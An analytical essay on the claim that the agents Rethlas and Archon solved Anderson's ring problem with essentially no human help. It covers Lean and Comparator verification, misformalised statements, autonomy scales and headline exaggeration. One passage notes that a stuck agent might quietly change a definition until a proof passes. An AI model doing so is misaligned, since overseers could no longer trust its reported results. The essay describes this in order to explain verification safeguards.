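The second round of First Proof used a stricter arrangement. Harvard FAS reports that the researchers ran every query themselves, without knowing which AI system they were using, so a system's developers could not nudge it when it got stuck. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives the best score in that round as six out of ten. Readers can credit that score to the system with more confidence than a result that its own developers supervised.

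For the Anderson run, the preprint gives no figure comparable to the twenty minutes a day, and the team does not say how often anyone read the Review Agent's reports. But someone was evidently paying attention at times. A person supplied the articles that Archon could not download, and the blueprint's author knew that Archon was using Kaplansky's criterion and proposed an alternative. The team also saved the project when exactly three obligations remained. Unless the team reconstructed that point from its records later, someone was following the proof closely near the end. At twenty minutes a day, a week of such attention would come to a little over two hours. The team's statement that people only downloaded files is compatible with this if whoever was watching kept any advice out of the main run.

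## What people had to check at the end

After Archon replaced the last "sorry" with a proof, someone still had to check that the final theorem in the code answered Anderson's question. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes what a theorem's statement means from whether its proof is valid.

### The automatic checks

The team compiled the whole project with Lean's build command and got no errors. A build can succeed even when a proof is incomplete, because Lean only prints a warning when a file contains "sorry". The editor's mark for a proved theorem can also appear beside a result that depends on an unfinished lemma elsewhere.

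Listing the axioms that the theorem depends on exposes any gap marked "sorry", because Lean treats each "sorry" as an axiom. A complete proof should depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. These let Lean treat two statements as equal when each implies the other, identify related objects when it forms a quotient, and use the axiom of choice, which Jensen's construction needs.

The team then ran Comparator, which compares the finished project with a short trusted file that states the theorem and has "sorry" in place of the proof. According to Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool builds both in a sandbox, which keeps the code from tampering with the rest of the computer. It checks that the theorem's statement and every definition it depends on are the same in both, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. Finally, it runs the proof again through Lean's kernel, the small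 program that checks proofs.

Comparing the definitions matters with an agent like Archon because an agent that is stuck on a proof might change a definition until the proof goes through, even without intending to deceive. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones, and recommends Comparator as the "gold standard" for high-risk cases.

Anyone who relies on Comparator still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the sandbox, Comparator itself and the statement in the trusted file. The logic and the software are the same for every theorem checked this way and are no particular reason to doubt this one. The statement is specific to Anderson's question, so a person has to read it.

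### Reading the specification

Ju and colleagues print the trusted file, Challenge.lean, in an appendix to both versions of the preprint. The file has about 30 lines, including comments, and contains two definitions and the main theorem. They write that a reviewer can judge it "without any knowledge of the proof".

| Lean code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `[CommRing R] [IsLocalRing R]` | $R$ is a commutative ring with a single largest ideal $M$ |
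| `∀ (A : ℕ → Ideal R), Antitone A` | For every decreasing sequence of ideals |
| `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s` | For every $k$ there is an $s$ |
| `A s ≤ (⨅ n, A n) ⊔ (IsLocalRing.maximalIdeal R) ^ k` | $A_s \subseteq \big(\bigcap A_n\big) + M^k$ |
| `(⨅ n, A n) = ⊥` | The intersection is zero (in the weak definition only) |
| `IsNoetherianRing R` | $R$ is Noetherian (in the main theorem only) |
| `IsWeaklyQuasiComplete R ∧ ¬ IsQuasiComplete R` | $R$ is weakly quasi-complete and not quasi-complete |

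Between ideals, `≤` means containment and `⊔` means the sum, which is the smallest ideal containing both. The definitions follow Problem 8a almost word for word, and the theorem states that a ring of the kind Anderson asked about exists. A few small differences from the original problem need some thought.

Lean's "Antitone" allows an ideal to repeat, so the sequence may stop shrinking. This makes no difference, because from the point where it stops, every ideal equals the intersection and the condition holds automatically.

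In the preprint's own definitions, $k$ starts at 1. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the code has one more case to satisfy. But $M^0$ is the whole ring $R$ by convention, and for $k=0$ the two conditions become

$$A_s \subseteq \Big(\bigcap A_n\Big) + R = R \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_s \subseteq R .$$

Every ideal satisfies both, so the extra case excludes no ring and the two versions of each definition describe the same rings. The sequence also starts at $A_0$ instead of $A_1$, which only shifts the labels by one.

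A reader could not assume that including zero is always harmless. If the condition had used the multiples of the number $k$ instead of $M^k$, the case $k=0$ would have forced some ideal in every sequence to equal the intersection, which is a much stronger requirement.

The word "Noetherian" appears only in the theorem, and a hurried reader might not notice its absence. Many authors use "local ring" only for Noetherian rings, but Mathlib does not. Without the Noetherian condition, the theorem would be much easier to prove. Let $S$ be the ring of fractions of polynomials in $X$ and $Y$ with rational coefficients, where denominators have a nonzero constant term, and let $E$ be the set of polynomials in $X^{-1}$ and $Y^{-1}$ with rational coefficients. Multiplying a term of $E$ by $X$ or $Y$ raises that variable's exponent by one, and the term becomes zero if the exponent turns positive. Let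 $S \oplus E$ be the ring in which the product of any two members of $E$ is zero.

The sums $s+e$, with $s$ in $S$ and $e$ in $E$, form a local ring in which every non-zero ideal contains the constants of $E$. A decreasing sequence of ideals can therefore have zero intersection only if it reaches zero, so the ring is trivially weakly quasi-complete. Setting $E$ to zero gives $S$, which is not weakly quasi-complete, so the larger ring is not quasi-complete. This is the Plan A that Rethlas abandoned. It works at once for rings that need not be Noetherian, but the result, though true, would not answer Anderson's question.

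### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A mistake in a definition can do the same damage. If someone had written `∃ s, ∀ (k : ℕ)` instead of `∀ (k : ℕ), ∃ s` in the definition of quasi-completeness, the code would require a single $s$ that works for every $k$.

Consider again the ring of fractions whose denominator is not divisible by 5, with the sequence $A_n = M^n$, whose intersection is zero. Under the correct definition one can choose $s = k$. Under the faulty one, some fixed $s$ would have to satisfy

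$$M^s \subseteq M^k \quad\text{for every } k ,$$

which is impossible because $5^s$ lies in $M^s$ but not in $M^{s+1}$. The ring would count as "not quasi-complete". It is weakly quasi-complete, so it would satisfy the main theorem, with a proof of a few lines in place of Jensen's construction. Lean would accept the proof. If the trusted file contained the same slip, Comparator would accept it too. Yet this ring is quasi-complete in Anderson's sense and has no bearing on the question.

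People can also catch this mistake by testing the definitions in the code against known results. Archon also formalized Chevalley's theorem that complete rings are quasi-complete. Archon could not have proved that theorem under the faulty definition, which makes it false. The completion of the ring of fractions fails the definition for the same reason as the ring itself. Anderson's test by quotients would be false as well. Such checks would not reveal a missing "Noetherian" in the main theorem, so a careful reading is still necessary.

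Mistakes of this kind are common enough that people plan for them. Google DeepMind maintains a collection of open problems stated in Lean, and Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures* includes an invitation to fix "misformalisations". *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a manual audit in which only about 43% of proofs from a small translation model were faithful to the original problem. That model is far weaker than Claude, so the figure is weak evidence about Archon's error rate, but it shows that a proof can pass Lean's checks without answering the original question.

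In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) recommended trusted files like the team's but warned that the statement in such a file can itself be wrong. Timothy Chow replied that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches an arbitrary theorem in a preprint, and that well-known open problems are easier. Anderson's problem is not famous, but its published statement includes the definitions, so readers can compare the Lean version against a fixed text.

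Mathlib also helps by already defining ideals, local rings and Noetherian rings, so the specification had to introduce only two notions. Someone checking Challenge.lean needs to read only 30 lines because Mathlib's contributors wrote and reviewed the rest. In the same discussion, Joseph Myers pointed out that the Google DeepMind collection needed more than 4,000 lines of material missing from Mathlib.

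The team also avoided a problem that can arise when Comparator checks answers to open questions. A trusted file can leave the answer blank for the solver to fill in with "true" or "false". But a solver could fill the blank with the original question and give a valid proof that the question is equivalent to itself, which wouldn't answer it. Reservoir therefore recommends a further check, possibly by a person, for every file with such a blank. Challenge.lean leaves out only the proof. Rethlas had already found a counterexample, so the team could write the negative answer into the theorem.

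### Readers outside the team

The team supplied both the proof and the statement used to judge it, so a check by someone outside the team would carry more weight than the team's own. The *Nature* article *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) cited the work as a demonstration of how to verify AI mathematics with Lean, but did not mention anyone outside the team who had examined the statement or the code.

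One example of such an examination is Reservoir's *ErdosUnitDistanceComparator*, a package labelled as an independent Comparator verification of Levent Alpöge's 2026 disproof of a version of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. It is separate from the package with the formalized disproof. Anyone can do the same for Anderson's problem, because the team has published its code and the 2014 list contains the definitions.

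The answer to Anderson's question would probably still be correct even if someone found a mistake in Challenge.lean. Rethlas's informal proof uses the definitions from the list directly, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached the same answer with a different ring.

### A proof that people checked themselves

The later version of the preprint contains a proof that nobody formalized, and its history gives an idea of the work that Lean took over. It solves Brian Conrad's problem about algebraic groups, which are roughly groups of matrices that satisfy polynomial equations. A one-parameter subgroup assigns a matrix in the group to each non-zero number $t$ in such a way that products go to products, for example

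$$t \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} t & 0\\ 0 & t^{-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two of them, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, are conjugate if a single matrix $g$ in the group satisfies $\mu(t) = g\,\lambda(t)\,g^{-1}$ for all $t$. Suppose such a $g$ exists with entries in a larger field $K$, whose elements all solve polynomial equations with coefficients in the original field $k$. Must there also be one with entries in $k$?

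For single matrices the answer can be no. Take the real matrices with determinant 1, and compare a quarter turn to the left with a quarter turn to the right. The matrices that turn one into the other have the form

$$g=\begin{pmatrix} a & b\\ b & -a\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det g = -a^2-b^2 .$$

The determinant is never 1 with real entries, but with complex entries it is 1 when $a=i$ and $b=0$. Rethlas proved that this never happens with one-parameter subgroups of any smooth connected affine algebraic group over any field.

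One might expect this from the group of all invertible matrices, where a change of basis makes every one-parameter subgroup diagonal, with powers of $t$ as its entries. Sorting the exponents gives a standard form, and two subgroups are conjugate exactly when their sorted lists agree. A larger field does not change the exponents, so it cannot make new pairs conjugate. For general groups, Rethlas replaced the sorted lists with a dominant chamber, a wedge-shaped region that contains one standard form for each conjugacy class.

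The two errors that Rethlas's checker missed are both in this central part of the argument. Conrad checked the proof carefully, and Ju and colleagues print the corrections as remarks from human experts. Rethlas had defined the chamber using only whole-number exponents, and the experts corrected this by defining it in the surrounding real vector space.

The other correction concerns the step that compares the chambers over $k$ and over a larger field. Rethlas cited a theorem from *Structure and classification of pseudo-reductive groups* for this step, but the theorem does not contain the claim needed. Conrad wrote that survey with Gopal Prasad, so he was unusually well placed to notice the error. The experts supplied a theorem from another work that does contain the claim.

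Rethlas's checker should have caught this kind of error. Lean would have rejected it, because a Lean proof can use a theorem only to justify claims that follow from the theorem's statement.

GPT-5.5 Pro's failed proof of the same result shows why expert readers were necessary. It started from the known case of perfect fields, which include the rational, real and complex numbers, and used a false claim from cohomology theory to extend the result to all fields. The argument is about a page long and looks like ordinary professional mathematics. Lauren Williams of First Proof told Castelvecchi that AI can produce something that "looks pretty convincing" and that finding the mistake takes a lot of time.

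For Anderson's problem, formalization spared people a reading like Conrad's, although probably an easier one. Rethlas's proof is about two pages long, and a specialist in formal fibers could perhaps have checked it within a day. That specialist would have been unlikely to rework Jensen's construction as well, since referees normally rely on published theorems. Archon did rework it, so the formalization also checked part of the older literature.

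A Lean proof would have saved more expert time on the algebraic groups problem, but the team would first have had to formalize much of the theory of these groups. The formal statement would also have taken longer to review.

### Whether 30 lines are "essentially no" involvement

The final check takes little work. Ju and colleagues report that manually reviewing the statements of the First Proof problems took five minutes. Reading Challenge.lean should take about as long for someone who knows the notation, and perhaps an hour for an algebraist who has to look up the symbols. The reader contributes no ideas to the proof and cannot affect the run, which has already ended. A formalization written entirely by people would need the same check. New problem statements on Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization are also reviewed, while Comparator verifies the solutions automatically.

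But the check is also necessary, because Comparator can only compare code with other code, not with a question that four mathematicians wrote in English. Until somebody makes that comparison, the project establishes only that a certain formula follows from Lean's axioms. Another AI could make it, and might well do so reliably, but then people would be trusting an AI's reading of mathematical prose, as well as of the 30 lines of code, and they had turned to Lean to avoid relying on such a reading.

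"Essentially no" is therefore a fair description of how much work this stage took. The stage was still necessary, and the team leaves it to people.

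## How the claim compares with autonomy scales and with the headlines

In February 2026, two months before the preprint appeared, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale for grading AI agents' autonomy in a paper about their mathematical agent Aletheia. Ju and colleagues cite that paper as related work but do not use its scale.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, modelled their scale on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars.

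| Level | Name | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| H | Primarily human | "Core mathematical content is human-generated; AI contributions are minor or auxiliary" |
| C | Human–AI collaboration | "both parties contribute in an essential way" |
| A | Essentially autonomous | AI produces all of the core mathematics "without any essential human intervention" |

A second scale grades the significance of the result: 0 for negligible novelty, 1 for minor novelty, 2 for work that a research journal would publish, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Keeping this scale separate from the autonomy scale matters because an AI can do something easy entirely by itself.

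The letter depends only on who produced the core mathematics. A result can still get an A when people choose the problem, write the prompts, pick out the good answers, check them, correct small mistakes and write the paper.

Feng and colleagues give an A to one of their own examples, a paper on eigenweights (constants that appear in formulas of arithmetic geometry), and describe it as a paper with "no human intervention". According to their "human-AI interaction card" for the paper, a short list of who did what, a person asked Aletheia for the eigenweights of one family of groups, received a correct answer, and then asked about a second family and then a third. Human authors wrote the final text, as they did for all of Aletheia's papers, because they believe only people can take responsibility for a paper.

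Neither the follow-up requests nor the person who downloaded articles for Archon contributed any mathematical ideas. Feng and colleagues did not count the help in their case as intervention. The Peking University team, Ju and colleagues, was more careful, writing "essentially no" intervention and naming the downloads.

The two teams also use "essentially" and "essential" differently. "Essentially no human intervention" means there was almost none, and a few downloads fit that description. "Without any essential human intervention" rules out important help, however small. The hint "Use Vieta's formulas" in Archon's First Proof run was only three words long, but it was essential if Archon could not have finished without it.

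The Anderson result gets an A if the team's account of Rethlas's run is complete, because Rethlas chose the ring and put the proof together. Who posed the question does not affect the grade. The result would probably still get an A if a person had guessed that the answer was no and told Rethlas to prove it. It would drop to a C if that person had also suggested looking at formal fibers, because finding that connection was the hard part.

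Level 2 seems right for significance. Farley's three-page article proving Anderson's neighbouring conjecture appeared in a research journal, the *Bulletin of the Korean Mathematical Society*, and a counterexample to Problem 8a should meet the same standard. But Feng and colleagues insist that only experts in the field can assign this grade. They also defined level 2 broadly enough to include the great majority of mathematicians' papers, so an A2 does not mean an agent is on a par with human mathematicians.

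The problem's age, which several headlines mention, is weak evidence of its difficulty. Feng and colleagues worked on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and concluded that many had stayed open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty". The same may be true of Anderson's question. Jensen's theorem was eight years old when the question appeared in print, and every result that Rethlas cites had been available since 2016, when Farley published the criterion for weak quasi-completeness.

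### Autonomous answers and human sorting

Feng and colleagues' Erdős study shows how much human work an answer rated A can involve. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 answers that passed its own checker. Mathematicians took until 21 December to narrow these down, and specialists then vetted those that remained.

Of the 200 answers they could clearly judge, 137 had fundamental flaws. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, which often made it trivial. Lean would not catch such a mistake. Thirteen answered the intended question, but nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The other four answers were new, though two of them settled only part of a problem.

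Each of the four answers gets an A, since Aletheia produced the mathematics and people corrected at most minor inaccuracies. Feng and colleagues call the study as a whole "semi-autonomous" because AI and human experts shared the checking. Both descriptions are fair, since the A applies to a single answer and "semi-autonomous" applies to the whole effort, including the sorting. For Anderson's problem, readers can assess only the autonomy of the single answer, because the Peking University team has not published how many attempts it made.

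For First Proof, the test of ten research problems, Feng and colleagues followed a stricter procedure. They copied the problem statements unchanged and used a prompt fixed in advance to check and extract the answers, so nobody had to edit or reformat them. But Aletheia's score of six combines the best answers from two runs that used different versions of the underlying model. According to a majority of the experts, one run solved four problems and the other five. On Problems 5, 7 and 8, only one of the two runs produced an acceptable answer. Nobody helped Aletheia during either run, but human experts had to determine which answers were good.

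Feng and colleagues propose that researchers publish at least the most important prompts and outputs for results with an A or a C. Ju and colleagues printed Rethlas's raw output but not the problem file it started from, so they meet half of this standard.

### A grade for each stage

A single-letter rating describes the Anderson work poorly because people and agents divided the labour differently at each stage. Tian and Narayanan (2026) offer a more suitable scale in *From Formulation to Articulation*. They devised it for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, but its definitions apply to any field.

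| Part of the work | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F: formulating the problem | People supply a specific target | AI proposes a change that materially alters the direction | AI identifies the question and explains its significance | |
| S: finding a solution | A direct prompt, perhaps with brief follow-ups | People and AI repeatedly exchange ideas and corrections | AI works in an automatic loop with tools, tests or several agents | |
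| A: checking the reasoning | Neither experts nor a proof assistant have checked all of it | The authors or their collaborators checked it | An independent expert checked it | A proof assistant such as Lean checked it |
| N: certifying computations | The proof needs none | Ordinary numerical evidence | A rigorous certificate | A certificate that others reproduced or that is part of a formal proof |
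| T: writing for human readers | AI produces the final text | Authors revise text that came largely from AI | People write or substantially reorganize the text | |

The F, S and T grades describe how people and AI shared the work. The A and N grades measure how strong the checking was, whether people or AI did it. Tian and Narayanan mark a grade with an asterisk when they inferred it from context, and leave it blank when the published account gives too little detail.

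Tian and Narayanan's scale covers the choice of problem, the prompting, the checking and the writing. It does not record how many attempts people made or how they selected among outputs. It also has no grade for comparing a formal statement with the original question, although Tian and Narayanan acknowledge that more complex proofs may need one.

Two other scales from 2026 are coarser. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, has five levels for AI research and development. At level 4 the AI plans and carries out work "within human-defined objectives", and at level 5 it also identifies the objectives. The model's developers rated their own tasks from level 2 to level 4, and concluded that rating each task separately is more informative than giving the whole workflow one level.

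*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes level 4 as its highest level of autonomy. At this level, a researcher brings an idea or "simply a well-posed question" and outlines a plan. The agent then works for hours or days and keeps a written report, while the researcher reviews its progress occasionally and evaluates the result. AI doesn't choose the question at any level. The definition of level 4 allows prompts and human checking, and it doesn't depend on how many outputs are discarded.

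Rethlas and Archon would reach level 4 on both scales. They could not reach level 5 in *ZGCM-1*, because people chose Anderson's question for them.

### The grades for the Anderson work

On Tian and Narayanan's scale, the stages come out as follows.

| Stage | Grade | Reason | Facts still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | F-0 | People took Problem 8a from a published list | Why they chose it, and how many other problems they tried |
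| Finding the proof | S-2 | Rethlas searched, planned, wrote and checked in an automatic loop | The problem file, the run logs and the number of runs |
| Formalizing the proof | S-2 for the work, A-3 for the result | Archon wrote the Lean code, and people supplied articles | The session logs, and who chose the articles and when |
| Checking the statement | No grade available | A person reviewed the 30-line specification | Who wrote and reviewed it, and whether anyone outside the team has done so |
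| Writing the paper | T-1 for the proof, T-2* for the rest | People edited Rethlas's proof for clarity | Whether AI drafted any other part |

The proof needs no numerical computation, so its N grade is 0.

F-0 is the most secure of these grades and also the least informative, because it applies whether people gave Rethlas a neutral question or told it which answer to prove. Which of these they did is the biggest open question about how much people contributed to the discovery.

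S-2 describes a way of working and does not rule out human steering. Tian and Narayanan give the same grade to a project whose author steered the agents throughout. The case for Rethlas's independence rests on the team's step-by-step account of the run, in which no person appears. Feng and colleagues' level A expresses this independence better than S-2 does.

For the formalization, the table extends the scale slightly. Tian and Narayanan use the S grades only for finding a solution, but the definitions fit Archon's loop of planning, proving and compiling just as well. Without this extension, Archon's main achievement would not affect the grade, because a proof gets A-3 whether people or agents wrote the Lean code. In one project they grade A-3, OpenAI's Codex wrote the formal proofs under human supervision, and the human authors wrote the theorem statements.

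Tian and Narayanan grade 24 results in information theory, which they chose as illustrations. All 24 get F-0 because people chose the problem, so the Anderson work is typical in that respect. Its combination of an automatic workflow with a formal proof is rarer. Seven of the 24 have an A-3, and only one of those seven has an S-2, for a project in which people also collaborated with the AI interactively. But 11 of the 24 have no S grade because their authors disclosed too little, and some of those 11 may have been just as automatic. Ju and colleagues describe their agents' work in more detail than those authors did, even without the logs.

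### Later claims from 2026

Several mathematicians who published AI-assisted proofs later in the year were more open about guiding the AI. In August, Y. Wu credited GPT-5.6 Sol with discovering a proof about the entropy of random bits, "under interactive guidance" as Tian and Narayanan describe it. Wu then simplified the argument, worked out a self-contained proof and wrote the paper. This is a weaker claim than "essentially no human intervention", but clearer, because the reader learns that a person took part in the search.

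In September, Hessam Mahdavifar and Ahmad Beirami proved the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, that no yes-or-no function of a string of random bits gives more information about a noisy copy of the string than a single bit of the original does. They were one of several teams to prove it within weeks. They disclosed that AI systems produced the proof and its detailed derivations under their "high-level direction and feedback". They described their role in a second part of the paper separately, because there they chose the constructions and the computational questions themselves. Ju and colleagues could have removed the ambiguity in their most quoted sentence by separating Rethlas's work from Archon's in the same way.

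Dimitris Papailiopoulos left even more of the writing and checking to AI than the Anderson project did. For a September paper on channels that randomly delete bits, Papailiopoulos posed the question and set the direction, while agents developed the arguments, reviewed one another's proofs and drafted the manuscript. Papailiopoulos admitted to not fully understanding the proof, so Tian and Narayanan infer an A-0 for it and treat the result as provisional. The result was less certain than the Anderson project's because neither an expert nor Lean had checked the whole argument.

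### How "essentially no" became "no"

On 13 April, nine days after the preprint appeared, DPEX Network carried a Bangkok Post story whose headline ends "in hours, with no human intervention". The agents ran for about 80 hours in total, spread over a week.

The Independent used three headlines on the same day. The first to appear on the news site Newswav was *Chinese AI cracks decade-old math problem without human oversight* (2026). A bullet-point summary followed an hour later as *AI in China cracks decade-old algebra problem without human intervention* (2026). Later that evening, the full story ran again with "without human input" in the headline. Peking University reposted that version on its news page as *Chinese AI cracks decade-old maths problem without human input* (2026), which helped spread a stronger claim than its own researchers had made.

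Of the three phrases, "without human intervention" is the closest to the truth. It leaves out the downloads, but little else if the team's account is complete. "Without human input" is wrong in any ordinary sense of the word, because people gave Rethlas its question and Archon some of its articles. "Without human oversight" is also wrong, because a person reviewed the specification and the team evidently followed the formalization at times. In version 1 of the preprint, Ju and colleagues wrote of "minimal human supervision".

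The Bangkok Post and The Independent both quote the team's sentence, including the qualifier "essentially", below their headlines. In the sentence just before the quotation, The Independent's reporter states without any qualifier that the system solved the problem and verified its findings "without any human intervention". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster that based its article on a South China Morning Post story, keeps "essentially" in its paraphrase and writes of "minimal human intervention" in its summary.

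The articles differ more in what they tell readers about the human work:

- The Independent quotes the team's remark that the human operator needed no mathematical judgement, but doesn't mention that the operator's task was to download articles. The quotation follows a sentence about solving the whole problem, so it seems to cover Rethlas's search too, whereas the team made the remark about the formalization.
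- NDTV does mention the downloads. But it reports that the human role "was limited to" them, while the team names checking the meaning of the formal statements as the main role left to people.
- Neither article mentions that check, and The Independent writes that the system verified its own findings.

The Independent also reports that the researchers solved the conjecture "within 80 hours of runtime", but that figure is for the formal verification, as NDTV correctly reports. The mistake is understandable because the main text of version 1 gives no separate time for Rethlas's search. If anything, the error makes the discovery seem less impressive, because readers will think the AI needed days to find an answer that it found in 45 minutes.

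Feng and colleagues had warned about this kind of coverage before the preprint appeared. They argue that exaggerated claims spread unchecked because few people can judge a new result in a specialized field. AI developers have an obvious incentive to exaggerate, and so do mathematicians, who attract more attention when they overstate how much AI contributed to their work. The mathematicians Feng and colleagues consulted wanted transparency about the AI's role and the result's technical importance. The headlines about Anderson's problem misstated the AI's role and offered only the problem's age as a sign of the result's importance.

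The claim met with more curiosity than resistance among people who follow mathematics closely. On 14 April ScienceBlogs told its German readers that the counterexample was remarkable because a machine, not a person, had found it. The post repeats The Independent's headline "without human intervention" but omits the team's qualifier. It also says that Matlas, the search engine, verified the proof, although Archon and Lean did that.

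One reader asked in the comments whether anybody was checking the second computer. Another pointed out that two systems that monitor each other need different programming, or a single fault could disable both. That worry is reasonable for Rethlas, whose generator and checker share a model. It applies much less to the formal proof, because Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, is not a language model.

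## What the team said about relieving mathematicians of routine work

In April, the team made a broader and less reassuring claim than the one added in some short news summaries of the Anderson result, that systems like this could free mathematicians from repetitive work. The summaries' version sounds more modest than "no human intervention" because it leaves the interesting part of mathematics to people.

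### Where the promise comes from

Ju and colleagues wrote in the preprint's abstract that their approach can "substantially reduce human effort", and in its conclusion that mathematical research can be "substantially automated using AI". Both phrases date from April, since The Independent quoted them in the story that Peking University reposted. Neither phrase is limited to repetitive work. If AI substantially automates research, it will take over some of the interesting work as well as the routine work.

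The team was most specific about checking proofs. In the introduction to the later version, it calls evaluating AI's research-level mathematics "a significant bottleneck that requires substantial human effort". Experts have to read the proofs, and even experienced ones sometimes misjudge an argument. The team turned to Lean, and so built Archon, mainly to spare experts this work.

The line about repetitive work does not appear in The Independent's story or in NDTV's summary of the South China Morning Post's report. It may be a journalist's gloss on "reduce human effort", or the South China Morning Post may have printed it and NDTV left it out. The Independent added that the system could work "faster than any human", but in the later version the team compares it with a mathematician "unfamiliar with the relevant literature", who would be much easier to beat than a specialist in formal fibers.

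By November, Dong was making a similar promise himself. In the profile *北大教授董彬：数学应走出数学，与AI共同进化* ("Peking University professor Dong Bin: mathematics should step outside mathematics and evolve together with AI"), Zhang Jing (张静, 2026) quotes Dong as looking forward to a mathematics that serves science and engineering better and is no longer stuck in "mechanized details". Dong wants mathematicians to set the direction and make the broad judgments while AI does most of the laborious derivation. The promise therefore summarizes Dong's hopes fairly, though it describes the preprint poorly.

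In *AI for Mathematics*, a survey first published in January, team members Ju and Dong (2026) set a higher goal than saving labour. They argue that AI should go beyond formal correctness, because "the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it offers". They also describe automation more cautiously than the preprint does. When a neural network finds patterns that suggest a conjecture, they call the automation limited, because people interpret the patterns and usually write and check the final proof. Rethlas and Archon automate much of that writing and checking, so the preprint's stronger language partly reflects better tools. But Ju and Dong kept the passage about insight in a version dated 5 May, a month after they announced the Anderson result, and by that standard the number of hours saved is a poor measure of the result's worth.

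### The estimate of "several person-months"

The preprint does contain one estimate of saved labour. After interviewing contributors to Mathlib, the team put an experienced formalization expert's output at 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. At that rate, the 19,448 lines of the Anderson project would take

$$\frac{19{,}448}{250}\approx 78 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{19{,}448}{150}\approx 130$$

working days, or about four to six months for one person. The team rounds this to "several person-months". Archon wrote about as much in an hour as such an expert writes in a day.

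The daily rate is an impression from interviews, not a measurement. The team does not say how many contributors it asked or what kind of mathematics they had in mind. Someone formalizing Jensen's construction would first have to understand it and the papers behind it, and might spend days on the transfinite recursion without writing a usable line. The work would then take longer than the daily rate suggests.

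Archon's wordy style, by contrast, raises the estimate, because the team applied the experts' rate for writing their own code to code that an expert would have written more briefly. If an expert needed half as many lines, the estimate would fall to between 39 and 65 days. With a third as many, it would be 26 to 43 days.

A much larger project shows how far line counts can mislead. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, which an expert working at the team's rate would need roughly 270 to 450 years to write. Within days it was cut to a version of 76,000 lines, which Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. That version would take the same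 expert one to two years. Archon's code is surely far less inflated than the first version, but its length is still a weak guide to the labour it replaced.

A bigger problem with the estimate is that it includes work nobody would otherwise have done. Mathematicians rarely formalize a new result in commutative algebra. They send it to a journal, where a referee reads it. Archon saved months compared with formalizing by hand, but compared with ordinary practice it saved perhaps a day of reading and gave greater certainty.

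Reducing the expertise mathematicians need may matter more than saving them time. The team says Archon needs only one or two people with a mathematical background, who can know almost nothing about formalization. If so, an algebraist who has never used Lean can get a formal proof without finding a collaborator who has. The team also says a formalization expert gives the best help, which doesn't contradict the first claim, since an expert can speed up work that Archon would finish anyway.

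### Chores and ideas

The Anderson project did not leave the routine work to the agents and the ideas to people, which is the division one would expect if the agents had relieved people of routine work.

| Work | Who did it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | Judgment, though the published list made it easy |
| Searching the literature | Rethlas | Partly routine, but it led to the key theorem |
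| Choosing the ring and planning the proof | Rethlas | The main mathematical idea |
| Downloading paywalled articles | People | A chore |
| Filling in skipped steps | Archon | Mostly routine |
| Writing the Lean code | Archon | Skilled, and often tedious |
| Comparing the formal statement with the question | People | Short, but it requires understanding |
| Tidying the code for Mathlib | Left to people | Skilled, and often tedious |
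| Explaining the result | People, starting from Rethlas's text | Judgment and writing |

The agents took over the work they could do, whether or not mathematicians would have wanted to be rid of it. The project's best idea, using Jensen's theorem, came from Rethlas. The dullest job was obtaining papers behind publishers' paywalls, which people had to do because the agent couldn't get access. Cleaning up the code for Mathlib is also closer to drudgery than to discovery, and people will have to do it if anyone wants to reuse the code.

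### A conjecture in p-adic Hodge theory

The division of labour on the problem that Jiahong Yu suggested to the team was closer to what Dong hoped for. The problem concerns curves over a $p$-adic counterpart of the complex numbers, in which distance depends on divisibility by a prime $p$, just as distance in the ring of fractions depended on divisibility by 5.

A vector bundle of rank $r$ attaches an $r$-dimensional space to each point of a curve. A Higgs bundle is a vector bundle with a Higgs field $\theta$, which near any point can be written as an $r \times r$ matrix of differentials. The $p$-adic Simpson correspondence translates certain Higgs bundles into bundles of another kind and back. It requires choosing a lifting, which extends the curve to a slightly larger ring of coefficients, and the translation may depend on that choice.

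A Higgs bundle is lift-independent if translating it with one lifting and translating back with another always returns the same bundle, up to isomorphism. Every bundle with $\theta = 0$ has this property, and the mathematicians wanted to know when these are the only ones. They knew of exceptions, but calculations in small ranks suggested that they were uncommon, so the hard part was finding conditions that rule them out.

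They first replaced lift-independence with a weaker property that is easier to calculate with, cohomological lift-independence. Then they made a guess. Let $g$ be the genus of the curve, which for a complex curve is the number of holes in the corresponding surface. They conjectured that $\theta$ must be zero for a cohomologically lift-independent bundle if

- $g$ is at least 2 and much larger than $r$;
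- the bundle is semistable, a balance condition familiar from the complex version of the correspondence;
- $\theta$ is nilpotent, meaning that some power of it is zero.

They had added nilpotency only to make the problem easier. Rethlas proved the conjecture without it, and replaced "much larger" with an explicit bound:

$$g \geq r^2 + 1 .$$

For rank 2, a genus of 5 is enough, and for rank 3, a genus of 10.

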